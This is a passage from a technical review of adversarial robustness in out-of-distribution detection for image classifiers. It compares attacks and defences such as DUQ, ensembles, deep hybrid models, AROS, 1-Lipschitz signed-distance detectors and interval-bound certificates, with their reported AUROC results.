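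DUE and DUQ may have survived on SVHN because the attack had no useful gradient to follow. With σ = 0.1, DUQ's score for a class is exp(−50m). Once m exceeds about 2.1, this is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store and is rounded to zero. If that happens for all ten classes, the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction. Vanishing gradients also occur in training, and were one reason researchers had abandoned networks like DUQ's. Something similar could happen in DUE when an image's features are far from all ten inducing points. The models would then look robust without being so. This explanation is a guess, because it depends on how far the SVHN features were from the centroids. Repeating the attack with the distance m as its target, instead of the score, would test it.

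### A second attack on DUQ and ensembles

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, reached the opposite conclusion about ensembles. They tested only attacks that make a model overconfident, so that it accepts images it should reject.

The attacks targeted ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The methods tested were DUQ, an ensemble of five networks and several versions of dropout, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The most effective attack pushed all the networks in an ensemble, or all the dropout passes, towards the class they already favoured, which removed the disagreement that both methods rely on. This attack needs a smaller perturbation than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to change the predicted label.

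The test of OOD detection used a mix of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 perturbed CIFAR-100 images. The most uncertain images were rejected first, and accuracy was measured on the rest. A perfect detector would reject all the CIFAR-100 images in the first 60% of rejections. On unperturbed images, all the methods detected OOD inputs adequately. As the perturbation budget grew, the methods began to reject CIFAR-10 images first instead. At a budget of 8/255, the attack completely broke the ensemble and the networks to which dropout had been added after training, while networks trained with dropout did somewhat better.

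Ledda and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that the ensemble was the least robust method. On ID images, 150-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the variance of its predictions to about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout, although the two had started at similar levels. Zeng and colleagues had found the ensemble fairly robust to one-step attacks with a budget of about 4/255. The number of steps is a likely reason for the disagreement, though the OOD data and the measure also differed.

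DUQ takes both its prediction and its uncertainty from the distance to the nearest centroid, so any change that moves an image's features towards a centroid makes the model more confident. Small perturbations of the CIFAR-100 images spoiled its uncertainty estimates, but larger ones did not reduce accuracy to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may place OOD images so far from the centroids that an attacker cannot move them all the way to one.

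A simpler explanation is that DUQ faced a weaker attack in this study. The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so unless it started from a random point, it could change a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, even if the budget was larger. The attacks on the ensemble and dropout took 150 steps of 0.002 and had no such limit. DUQ's partial survival is therefore no better evidence than the ensemble's was in the earlier study.

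Ledda and colleagues mention SNGP and DDU as methods of the same type as DUQ but do not attack them. Their results therefore make the ensemble look worse without making spectral normalisation look better.

### Attacks with a constraint switched on and off

No published experiment appears to have attacked the OOD scores of the same classifier with and without spectral normalisation. Farnia and colleagues came closest. They attacked classifiers with and without it, but measured whether ID images were still labelled correctly. Better accuracy under attack need not mean better OOD detection, as the example of the dog and the house number showed.

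In a related report from Sandia National Laboratories, *Effects of Jacobian Matrix Regularization on the Detectability of Adversarial Samples*, Eydenberg, Khanna and Custer (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel. Like spectral normalisation, the penalty makes the network less steep, but it acts on the network as a whole and only around the training images. Unlike DUQ's penalty, it does not keep the network sensitive to changes in the input.

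They then attacked CIFAR-10 images to change their predicted labels and used two OOD detectors to tell the attacked images from clean ones. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance in feature space, and the other used the local geometry of the features around each image. The penalty had a significant effect on detection, and in some cases it made an attack detectable that had been undetectable on the ordinary network. Some evidence suggested that it also helped against attacks designed to produce very confident predictions, which such detectors tend to miss.

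The proposed mechanism is that a smoother network forces the attacker to make a larger change to the image, which is easier to notice. This works only if the attacker can make larger changes. The Sandia experiments set no limit on the size of the change, whereas Zeng and colleagues fixed one in advance. The Sandia attackers also knew that there was a detector but not which one, so they did not optimise their images against it. Eydenberg and colleagues call this a strong assumption and recommend testing against an attacker who knows the detector. An attack on SNGP's confidence is such a test, because the confidence is the detection score.

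Adversarial training is the other obvious defence. Zeng and colleagues also attacked ensembles of adversarially trained networks, but comparing these with SNGP doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the output layer and the number of networks also differ. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) examines adversarial training for Dirichlet-based models, which predict a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them. Attacks also defeated these models' OOD detection. Training on perturbed images, whether the perturbations targeted the label or the uncertainty, improved results on either ID or OOD data but rarely achieved high robustness on both.

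## Deep hybrid models under stronger attacks

Zeng and colleagues attacked SNGP with ten steps and perturbed only the OOD images. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) used 1,000 steps in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* and perturbed the ID images too. They attacked several detectors, including the deep hybrid model, which uses spectral normalisation. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 100% on clean images, but under attack its AUROC fell below 5%. Detectors without spectral normalisation did just as badly, so the constraint gave no visible protection, though any small difference it made would be undetectable under an attack this strong.

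### A flow in place of the Gaussians

The deep hybrid model resembles DDU, which fits one Gaussian per class to a network's features. Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, which can fit distributions of much more varied shape. A flow converts each feature vector h into another vector z of the same length through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps until the z vectors of the training images follow a standard Gaussian. The log-density of h is then

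log p(h) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of rates at which z changes with h. The second term corrects for stretching. Suppose there is one feature, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the flow has learned z = (h − 10)/2. A feature value of 12 gives z = 1, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.242. The flow halves distances, so the density at h is half of that, or 0.121. A real flow has many nonlinear steps and can fit curved or separate clusters.

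Earlier researchers had applied flows directly to pixels, but flows trained on CIFAR-10 tended to assign higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, because they mostly learned local detail. Cao and Zhang therefore attached the flow to a classifier's features and trained the two together. The loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times the negative log-density, and the density is the detection score.

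### Why the model needs spectral normalisation

Cao and Zhang wanted the density of the image, but the flow gives the density of its features. The two densities can rank images differently if the network shrinks the distances within some groups of images more than within others. Suppose images vary in ten independent ways, and the network halves the distances between house numbers while leaving those between animals unchanged. The house numbers' features are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as dense as the images, so house numbers look far more familiar than they should.

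Spectral normalisation is supposed to prevent this by making the network bi-Lipschitz, which also limits how much it can change volumes. For example, Cao and Zhang consider ten residual blocks whose inner functions have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, and data that vary in three dimensions. They estimate that such a network would typically change volumes by a factor of about 1.14, although the theorem allows a factor of about 24 in the worst case. For the Wide ResNet they followed the SNGP paper and set c = 6, which gives no lower bound. A lower bound would require a stricter constraint, but they warn that a very strict one could harm detection by preserving meaningless pixel distances.

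### Perfect scores on clean images

These are Cao and Zhang's AUROCs for Wide ResNet-28-10, averaged over ten runs.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.3 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 85.4 |
| SNGP | 97.8 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 86.3 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 81.1 |
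| Flow only | 99.8 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Deep hybrid model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The flow accounts for most of the gain, and spectral normalisation adds 0.2 to 5.5 points. Cao and Zhang report that results were unstable without spectral normalisation, reaching 100% in some runs and falling below 90% in others. They also report 100% with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant.

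A perfect score on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is strictly impossible because the two test sets share at least one image, a van labelled as a car in one and a bus in the other, and CIFAR-10 contains a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". But a handful of such images would barely affect the rounded figures. Five OOD images that outscored every ID image would lower the AUROC by only 0.05 points. The more serious problem is that others have not been able to repeat the result.

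### An attempt to reproduce them

Cao and Zhang did not publish their code. For a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, Schlumbom (2024) rebuilt the method from its description and searched widely for good settings. The table compares the density with softmax confidence from the same networks.

| AUROC (%) | Density | Softmax confidence |
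|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 70.7 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 62.3 | 80.1 |

The CIFAR-10 model was good but not exceptional, with results close to DDU's. The CIFAR-100 model was much worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than its own softmax confidence, as other researchers had found with the Gaussian density. In *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the published version of this work, Schlumbom and Frank (2025) conclude that a score of 100% is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The original description left several choices open, so a different implementation might do better than theirs.

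The main difficulty was the weight λ. With Cao and Zhang's value of 0.06, the AUROC was around 50%. In short training runs, raising λ from 0.00359 to 0.00367 reduced the AUROC on SVHN from 94.6% to 54.9%. Schlumbom attributes this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. The network can raise every image's density by squeezing all the features together, which is feature collapse.

The incentive to shrink the features is large. Halving the spread of all 640 features allows every log-density to rise by 640 × ln 2, or 444. With λ = 0.06, this lowers the loss by 27, whereas a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a classification loss of only 2.3. Cao and Zhang may have averaged the log-density over the features. Their 0.06 would then correspond to about 0.0001 in Schlumbom's version, well below the point of collapse.

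Spectral normalisation had little effect on success or failure at the original setting. Accuracy dropped when c was below 2, and c = 2.5 or 3 worked well. Above about 4, the constraint seemed to have hardly any effect. Without spectral normalisation, Schlumbom did not see the instability that Cao and Zhang reported. These results make it doubtful that c = 6 produced Cao and Zhang's five-point gains.

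Schlumbom also tested directly whether the network preserved volumes. On the two-moons data, the model's probabilities should add up to 1 over the whole plane, but the total was about 0.4. Tightening c to 0.2 raised the total to 0.995 but reduced accuracy from 100% to 91%. On a harder problem with five concentric rings, accuracy was 94% at c = 0.9 and 20% at c = 0.1, which is no better than guessing. A tight enough constraint can therefore preserve volumes as the theory requires, but it may also stop the classifier from working.

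### Attacking ID and OOD images together

Mirzaei and Mathis perturbed every ID image to raise its OOD score and every OOD image to lower it. They used PGD with 1,000 steps, ten random starting points and a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for ImageNet. The steps could together cover 2.5 times the budget, so the step size did not restrict this attack, though it may have restricted the one on DUQ.

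The next table compares the deep hybrid model with two scores computed from an ordinary classifier without spectral normalisation. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean images, then under attack.

| AUROC (%), clean / attacked | Deep hybrid model | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 100.0 / 1.8 | 87.9 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 100.0 / 4.5 | 91.8 / 1.4 | 99.1 / 0.6 |
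| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 2.6 | 75.4 / 0.2 | 75.0 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 100.0 / 0.8 | 71.4 / 3.6 | 98.4 / 0.6 |

Another table in the same paper gives 0.0% instead of 2.6% for the hybrid model on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but the conclusion is the same. When the hybrid model was trained on ImageNet, its clean AUROC ranged from 76% to 83% on five OOD datasets, and its AUROC under attack never exceeded 0.4%.

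The ordinary detectors fail about equally. Softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which recalibrates the class probabilities, all end below 5%. So do most of the other undefended detectors that Mirzaei and Mathis trained by special methods without spectral normalisation. Differences of two or three points mean little this close to zero. A smaller attack budget that left some detectors partly working would better test whether spectral normalisation helps or harms, provided that the same network was trained with and without it.

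The theory gives no reason to expect protection at c = 6. This cap also does not apply to the flow, which can make the score even steeper.

### Did anyone retrain the hybrid model?

Mirzaei and Mathis needed a working model, because PGD uses the gradients of the model it attacks. They probably trained their own, since they give results for ImageNet, which Cao and Zhang did not use as training data. They report a clean AUROC of 99.1% for CIFAR-10 against iSUN, a dataset of scenes, whereas Cao and Zhang reported 100%. This suggests they measured the clean results again instead of copying them. If so, they nearly reproduced figures that Schlumbom could not. If they copied some of the clean results, those results describe a different network from the attacked results in the same table.

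The paper's other tests make the perfect scores look odd. The hybrid model had a clean AUROC of 90.8% when it was trained on a random 60% of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the rest, and 92.6% on handwritten digits split the same way. A detector that separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 without error should score higher on digits.

The perfect scores also fell under ordinary corruption. Mirzaei and Mathis applied the usual 15 corruptions to both the ID and the OOD images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the hybrid model's average AUROC was 72.2%, almost the same as the 72.5% of VOS, a method that trains on artificial outliers and has no spectral normalisation. On clean images, the hybrid model had been 12 points ahead of VOS, so either it relied on a fragile signal or the clean figures are wrong.

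### Training on perturbed outliers

Detectors built to resist attack use adversarial training, but ordinary adversarial training on ID images is not enough. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC under attack from 0.0% to 16.0% for softmax confidence and from 4.3% to 25.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, both still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Three earlier methods add OOD images to training. ALOE, from Jiefeng Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, perturbs images from an outside dataset to make the network's predictions as uneven as possible, and trains the network to give all classes equal probability anyway. ATD, from 2022, trains a discriminator to tell ID examples from OOD examples produced by a generator, while an attacker perturbs both. RODEO uses a diffusion model and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to generate OOD images that resemble the training data.

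AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, does not need OOD images. The table gives the results of all four methods under the same attack. For ImageNet, the OOD data are the textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| AUROC (%), clean / attacked | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 78.8 / 16.1 | 82.0 / 37.1 | 75.6 / 37.8 | 88.2 / 80.1 |
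| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 83.5 / 26.6 | 87.9 / 39.0 | 83.0 / 38.2 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 43.6 / 1.3 | 57.5 / 12.1 | 61.5 / 29.0 | 74.3 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 74.0 / 18.1 | 72.5 / 27.6 | 76.9 / 31.4 | 81.5 / 70.6 |
| ImageNet vs textures (4/255) | 76.2 / 21.8 | 74.2 / 15.7 | 71.3 / 19.4 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| ImageNet vs iNaturalist (4/255) | 78.9 / 19.4 | 72.5 / 12.6 | 72.7 / 15.0 | 84.6 / 75.3 |

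ALOE, ATD and RODEO were more robust than the hybrid model on almost every test, but all of them still did worse than guessing here. Their originally reported results were better, but came from easier tests. ALOE was tested with an attack budget of 1/255, and ATD and RODEO were tested on several OOD datasets pooled together, including easy ones such as MNIST.

Some of the comparison figures are also unreliable. On two further OOD datasets, ALOE and ATD have the same clean and attacked AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 model as for the CIFAR-100 model. Eight matches to a tenth of a point are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied figures into the wrong rows.

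The three earlier methods gain robustness but become worse at detecting clean out-of-distribution images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they scored 6 to 12 points below the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, and ALOE's CIFAR-100 model did worse than chance on clean CIFAR-10 images. The defences may not account for the whole loss, because the methods use different networks. AROS matched softmax confidence on clean near-OOD images, but when trained on CIFAR-100 it scored 17 points below the undefended Mahalanobis distance on SVHN. Its first stage also generates a ten-step attack on every training image, which requires roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

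### How AROS stabilises the features

AROS starts with an adversarially trained classifier and, like DDU, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It then draws points from the low-density edges of these Gaussians as fake OOD features. The remaining layers learn to separate the real features from the fake ones.

The first of these layers is a neural differential equation, which starts from the features and changes them continuously for a fixed time. An equilibrium is a point where the features stop changing, and it is stable if features that start nearby move back towards it. For example, dz/dt = −2(z − 1) has a stable equilibrium at z = 1. Over the five units of time that AROS uses, a perturbation of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 0.00002. With +2 in place of −2, it would grow to about 11,000.

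With many features, the equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives has a negative real part, which is a Lyapunov stability condition. This holds whenever each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. AROS adds loss terms that encourage this pattern and another that places the training features near equilibria.

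A final layer with two outputs gives the probability that the input is OOD. Its weight matrix is orthogonal, so its singular values all equal 1. This is stricter than spectral normalisation, which caps only the largest singular value, but AROS applies it to just one layer. Mirzaei and Mathis tested each part's contribution for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Version of AROS | Clean AUROC (%) | Attacked AUROC (%) |
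|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Classifier without adversarial training | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary loss without the stability terms | 81.4 | 17.6 |

The stability terms mattered most, but the orthogonal layer also added 13 points under attack, many times the run-to-run spread of 1.6 reported for the full method. This is some evidence that controlling a layer's singular values can improve a detection score under attack, at least in combination with the other parts.

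That result should also be treated with caution. The version without adversarial training starts from an ordinary classifier, whose features an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can usually move almost anywhere. The layers on top receive only those features, so an AUROC of 56.7% under attack is surprisingly high. A stable system shrinks differences between nearby inputs, and it can also shrink the gradients that PGD follows. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from PGD lacking useful gradients, as may have happened with DUQ.

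Results from two further attacks partly address this concern. AutoAttack, which normally includes a gradient-free random search, lowered the full method's AUROC only from 80.1% to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. But doubling the PGD budget to 16/255 still left it at 70.3%, although a large enough budget must eventually defeat any detector. The Lyapunov theorem cannot resolve the concern, because it guarantees recovery only from sufficiently small perturbations and gives no bound on their size, and the loss only encourages the theorem's condition at the training features.

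## One-Lipschitz networks and guaranteed detection scores

None of the defences in the previous section comes with a proof of how far an attacker can lower its AUROC. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 allows such a proof, because no perturbation can change its score by more than the perturbation's length. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) builds a detector on this principle. Its guarantee is useful on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the detector is only slightly better than guessing even before an attack.

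### Holding the constant at 1 without losing the signal

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Constraining each layer in this way is by far the most common way to build a network with a known constant, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). DDU and SNGP use coefficients of 3 or 6, which allow bounds on the network's constant in the trillions or more, too large to guarantee anything useful.

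Spectral normalisation with c = 1 would also give a Lipschitz constant of 1, provided that it used the true norm of each convolution and that no other component added stretch. But it weakens the signal. The example matrix from earlier has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, and dividing it by 6.71 reduces them to 1 and 0.33. If ten such layers each shrink the same difference between two images to a third of its size, only 0.002% of it remains.

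*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detectors, avoids this by keeping all of a layer's singular values close to 1. It divides a weight matrix M by its spectral norm, then repeatedly replaces it with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. Each replacement turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, which leaves 1 unchanged and raises smaller values. Starting from 0.33, five rounds give 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. The resulting matrix is nearly orthogonal, so it changes the direction of vectors but hardly changes their length.

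The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU turns (3, −5) into (3, 0), so a small change to the second number has no effect. GroupSort instead sorts the numbers in each group, so (3, −5) becomes (−5, 3) and no number is lost. For pooling, the network replaces each patch of values with its Euclidean norm.

These layers preserve the effect of small changes, but they can map different inputs to the same output. GroupSort, for example, maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2), so feature collapse is still possible. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also builds a lower bound into the network, and tests it on a clothing classifier, with digits and letters as OOD data.

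### Learning the distance to the training data

Béthune and colleagues use a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance function, which is an input's distance to the boundary of the region the training data occupy, positive inside the region and negative outside. If the data fill the interval from 0 to 2 on a line, the point 1 scores 1, the point 0 scores 0 and the point 5 scores −3.

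The network learns this by separating training images (y = 1) from artificial OOD images (y = −1). For an image with score f, the loss is

λ max(0, m − yf) − yf.

The first term penalises scores that are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it. The second rewards high scores for training images and low scores for artificial ones. An unconstrained network could reduce this loss without limit by scaling up its scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, two images' scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the images, so it can at best make the score change as fast as the distance. Béthune and colleagues prove that the optimal score is the signed distance plus m.

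The artificial images begin as random noise, so the method needs no real OOD data. It moves each image part of the way towards the network's current boundary, trains the network on the results and repeats. The theorem assumes that these images fill all the space outside the training region except for a narrow gap, which no practical sample can do in 3,072 dimensions. The robustness guarantee does not need this assumption, because it depends only on the Lipschitz constant and holds even if the network has learned the distance badly.

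On the two-moons data, an ordinary network trained with a standard classification loss had a Lipschitz constant of at least 259. A perturbation of size 0.01 can change its score by about 2.6, compared with at most 0.01 for the 1-Lipschitz network.

### A lower bound on AUROC

Suppose an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε perturbs both ID and OOD images. A 1-Lipschitz score falls by at most ε on an ID image and rises by at most ε on an OOD image. If the ID image in a pair originally scored more than 2ε higher, the pair therefore stays in the correct order. This gives

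AUROC under attack ≥ P(ID score − OOD score > 2ε),

where the probability is over random pairs of clean images. In terms of the score distributions, the right-hand side is

∫ F_OOD(t) p_ID(t + 2ε) dt,

where F_OOD(t) is the share of OOD images scoring at most t and p_ID is the density of the ID scores. The paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which would make the bound rise as the attack grew stronger. This must be a misprint, since its reported values fall.

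For example, if ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the ID mean is 2 higher, the difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The certified AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds 2ε, or ε if the attacker can perturb only the OOD images.

| Budget ε | Certified AUROC, both attacked | Certified AUROC, only OOD attacked |
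|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 76% |

The calculation uses only clean scores, so it takes no more computation than an ordinary AUROC. The result holds for every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained each detector on a single class, such as the digit 3 or airplanes, and used the dataset's other nine classes as OOD data. They compared it with DeepSVDD, which trains a network to map the training images close to one point and scores each image by its distance from that point. The table gives average AUROCs over the ten classes. The attacks use PGD with three random restarts.

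| Euclidean budget | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, DeepSVDD attacked | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, DeepSVDD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (0.03) | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| 16/255 (0.06) | 89.9% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 48.8% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| 36/255 (0.14) | 78.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 38.4% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 57.5% | 89.8% | 84.5% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 9.2% |
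| 255/255 (1.00) | not reported | 68.2% | 61.9% | not reported | 39.8% | 0.1% |

On clean images, the signed-distance detector averaged 95.5% on MNIST and 57.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 94.8% and 64.8% originally reported for DeepSVDD. Of two older methods that do not use neural networks, the one-class support vector machine scored 91.3% on MNIST and 64.8% on CIFAR-10, and the isolation forest scored 92.3% and 55.4%.

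The certified budgets are much smaller than the perturbations allowed in the attacks on AROS. Those attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 1.74, 55 times the smallest budget in the table and six times the largest certified one. The certified AUROC for CIFAR-10 drops below 50% at a length of 0.06, which an attacker can reach by changing one colour value of one pixel by 16 levels.

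The MNIST certificate is more useful, although it varies greatly between digits. At a budget of 0.28, it guarantees an AUROC of 96.2% for the digit 0 but only 14.1% for the digit 2.

The attacked AUROCs come from a single run, whereas the certified ones are averages over ten. This may explain why the detector scored higher on attacked CIFAR-10 images (59.0%) than on clean ones (57.4%). In that run, the airplane detector scored 80.1% under the weakest attack, although the clean average for airplanes was 68.2% ± 4.5. At larger budgets, the gap between the detector and DeepSVDD (53.9% against 9.2%) is too large to attribute to variation between runs.

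At the larger budgets, the certified AUROC is far below the AUROC under attack, partly because orthogonal convolutions are hard to build. According to the paper, the average steepness of the score on image data rarely exceeds 0.3, so a perturbation typically moves the score about a third as far as the certificate allows. Better convolutions might improve the certificate by letting the network separate ID and OOD scores more widely.

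The guarantee did not visibly reduce detection performance on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the detector scored seven points below DeepSVDD on clean images. Choosing the margin separately for each class raised its average to 62.1%, but this requires OOD images from the test classes. When the researchers trained the detector on cats and tested it on dogs, AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They attribute this to Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiments do not include the same method with an unconstrained network, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the constraint causes.

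### From one class to many

These AUROCs are not comparable with the 90% or more that SNGP and DDU reached. Those detectors were trained with the labels of all ten CIFAR-10 classes and then had to detect images from other datasets. A detector trained only on airplanes has no class labels from which to learn which features matter, and its OOD images come from the same dataset as the airplanes.

The proof also works for a classifier with ten logits. The energy score changes no faster than the logits, so in a 1-Lipschitz classifier a perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε, and the same bound on AUROC applies. For softmax confidence, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 with respect to the logits, and a direct calculation lowers this to √2/4 (about 0.35). The smaller constant doesn't make softmax confidence a better score, because the softmax also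 compresses the differences between images.

Work on 1-Lipschitz classifiers usually certifies labels rather than detection scores. If the largest logit exceeds the next largest by g, no perturbation shorter than g/√2 can change the label. Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. If the network confidently labels an image of a house number "truck", that wrong label is also certified against large perturbations.

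*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this result into a detector of attacks on ID images. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and an attack has changed an image's label to "truck". Before the attack, another logit was larger than the "truck" logit. The attack can change the difference between the two by at most 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, so the attacked image has a gap of 0.71 or less. A detector that rejects every image with such a gap catches all successful attacks within the budget, but it also rejects clean images near a class boundary.

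This method can reject most clean images. Zhang and colleagues had no useful global Lipschitz constant for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, so they estimated a local one for each image. At a budget of 0.5, one version of their detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%. The method would also fail to flag the confidently misclassified house number, because that image's gap is large.

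### Interval bounds

A different kind of proof calculates the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ for pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01. The output then lies between 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35 and 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each logit and therefore an upper limit on the confidence. The ranges can widen quickly with depth, because the method doesn't account for the fact that neurons may not all reach their extreme values at the same time.

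Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks to keep this limit low around OOD images. Their method, GOOD, used 50 million photographs from an outside collection as OOD training data. Because some of these photographs show CIFAR-10 classes, they also trained a version that enforces the limit only on the easiest 80% of the OOD images in each batch.

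A GOOD certificate covers any change of up to ε to each pixel value of an OOD image, while ID images stay clean. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.01 allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.55, but only if they are spread over all the pixels. A Euclidean limit of 0.55 would also allow an attacker to concentrate the change on a few pixels, so neither certificate can replace the other.

| AUROC (%) | ε | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
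|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10, GOOD | 0.03 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| MNIST vs letters, GOOD | 0.3 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, GOOD | 0.01 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, GOOD (80%) | 0.01 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, ProoD | 0.01 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

The SVHN result shows that a strong certificate is possible when the ID and OOD images look very different and the OOD training images resemble the test ones. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, full GOOD training guaranteed an AUROC slightly above 50%, but its clean AUROC was 14 points lower than an ordinary network's. AROS kept 80.1% under a harder attack, though without a guarantee.

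GOOD also needs fairly shallow networks to keep the intervals narrow. The same group's follow-up, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), retrained GOOD, which classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and never reached 25% on CIFAR-100. The follow-up introduces ProoD, which uses a standard ResNet for classification and trains a separate five-layer network to estimate P(ID). ProoD combines their outputs with the minimax formula from the SNGP papers, in which a low P(ID) moves the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes.

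Interval bounds give an upper limit on ProoD's estimate of P(ID). If that limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, ProoD's confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, even if the attacker raises the ResNet's confidence to 1.

ProoD was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary network. Its certified and attacked AUROCs on SVHN differ by less than a point, so tighter proofs would hardly raise the certified one. A larger gain would require improving the small network. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method gives a useful bound on how many attacked OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of ID images. An AUROC of 53% guarantees little to someone choosing such a threshold.

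### Random smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's output for an image with its average output over many noisy copies of that image. This average changes gradually as the image changes, even where the original output changes sharply, so the method needs no constraint on the weights. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) proves that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, each averaged class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ.

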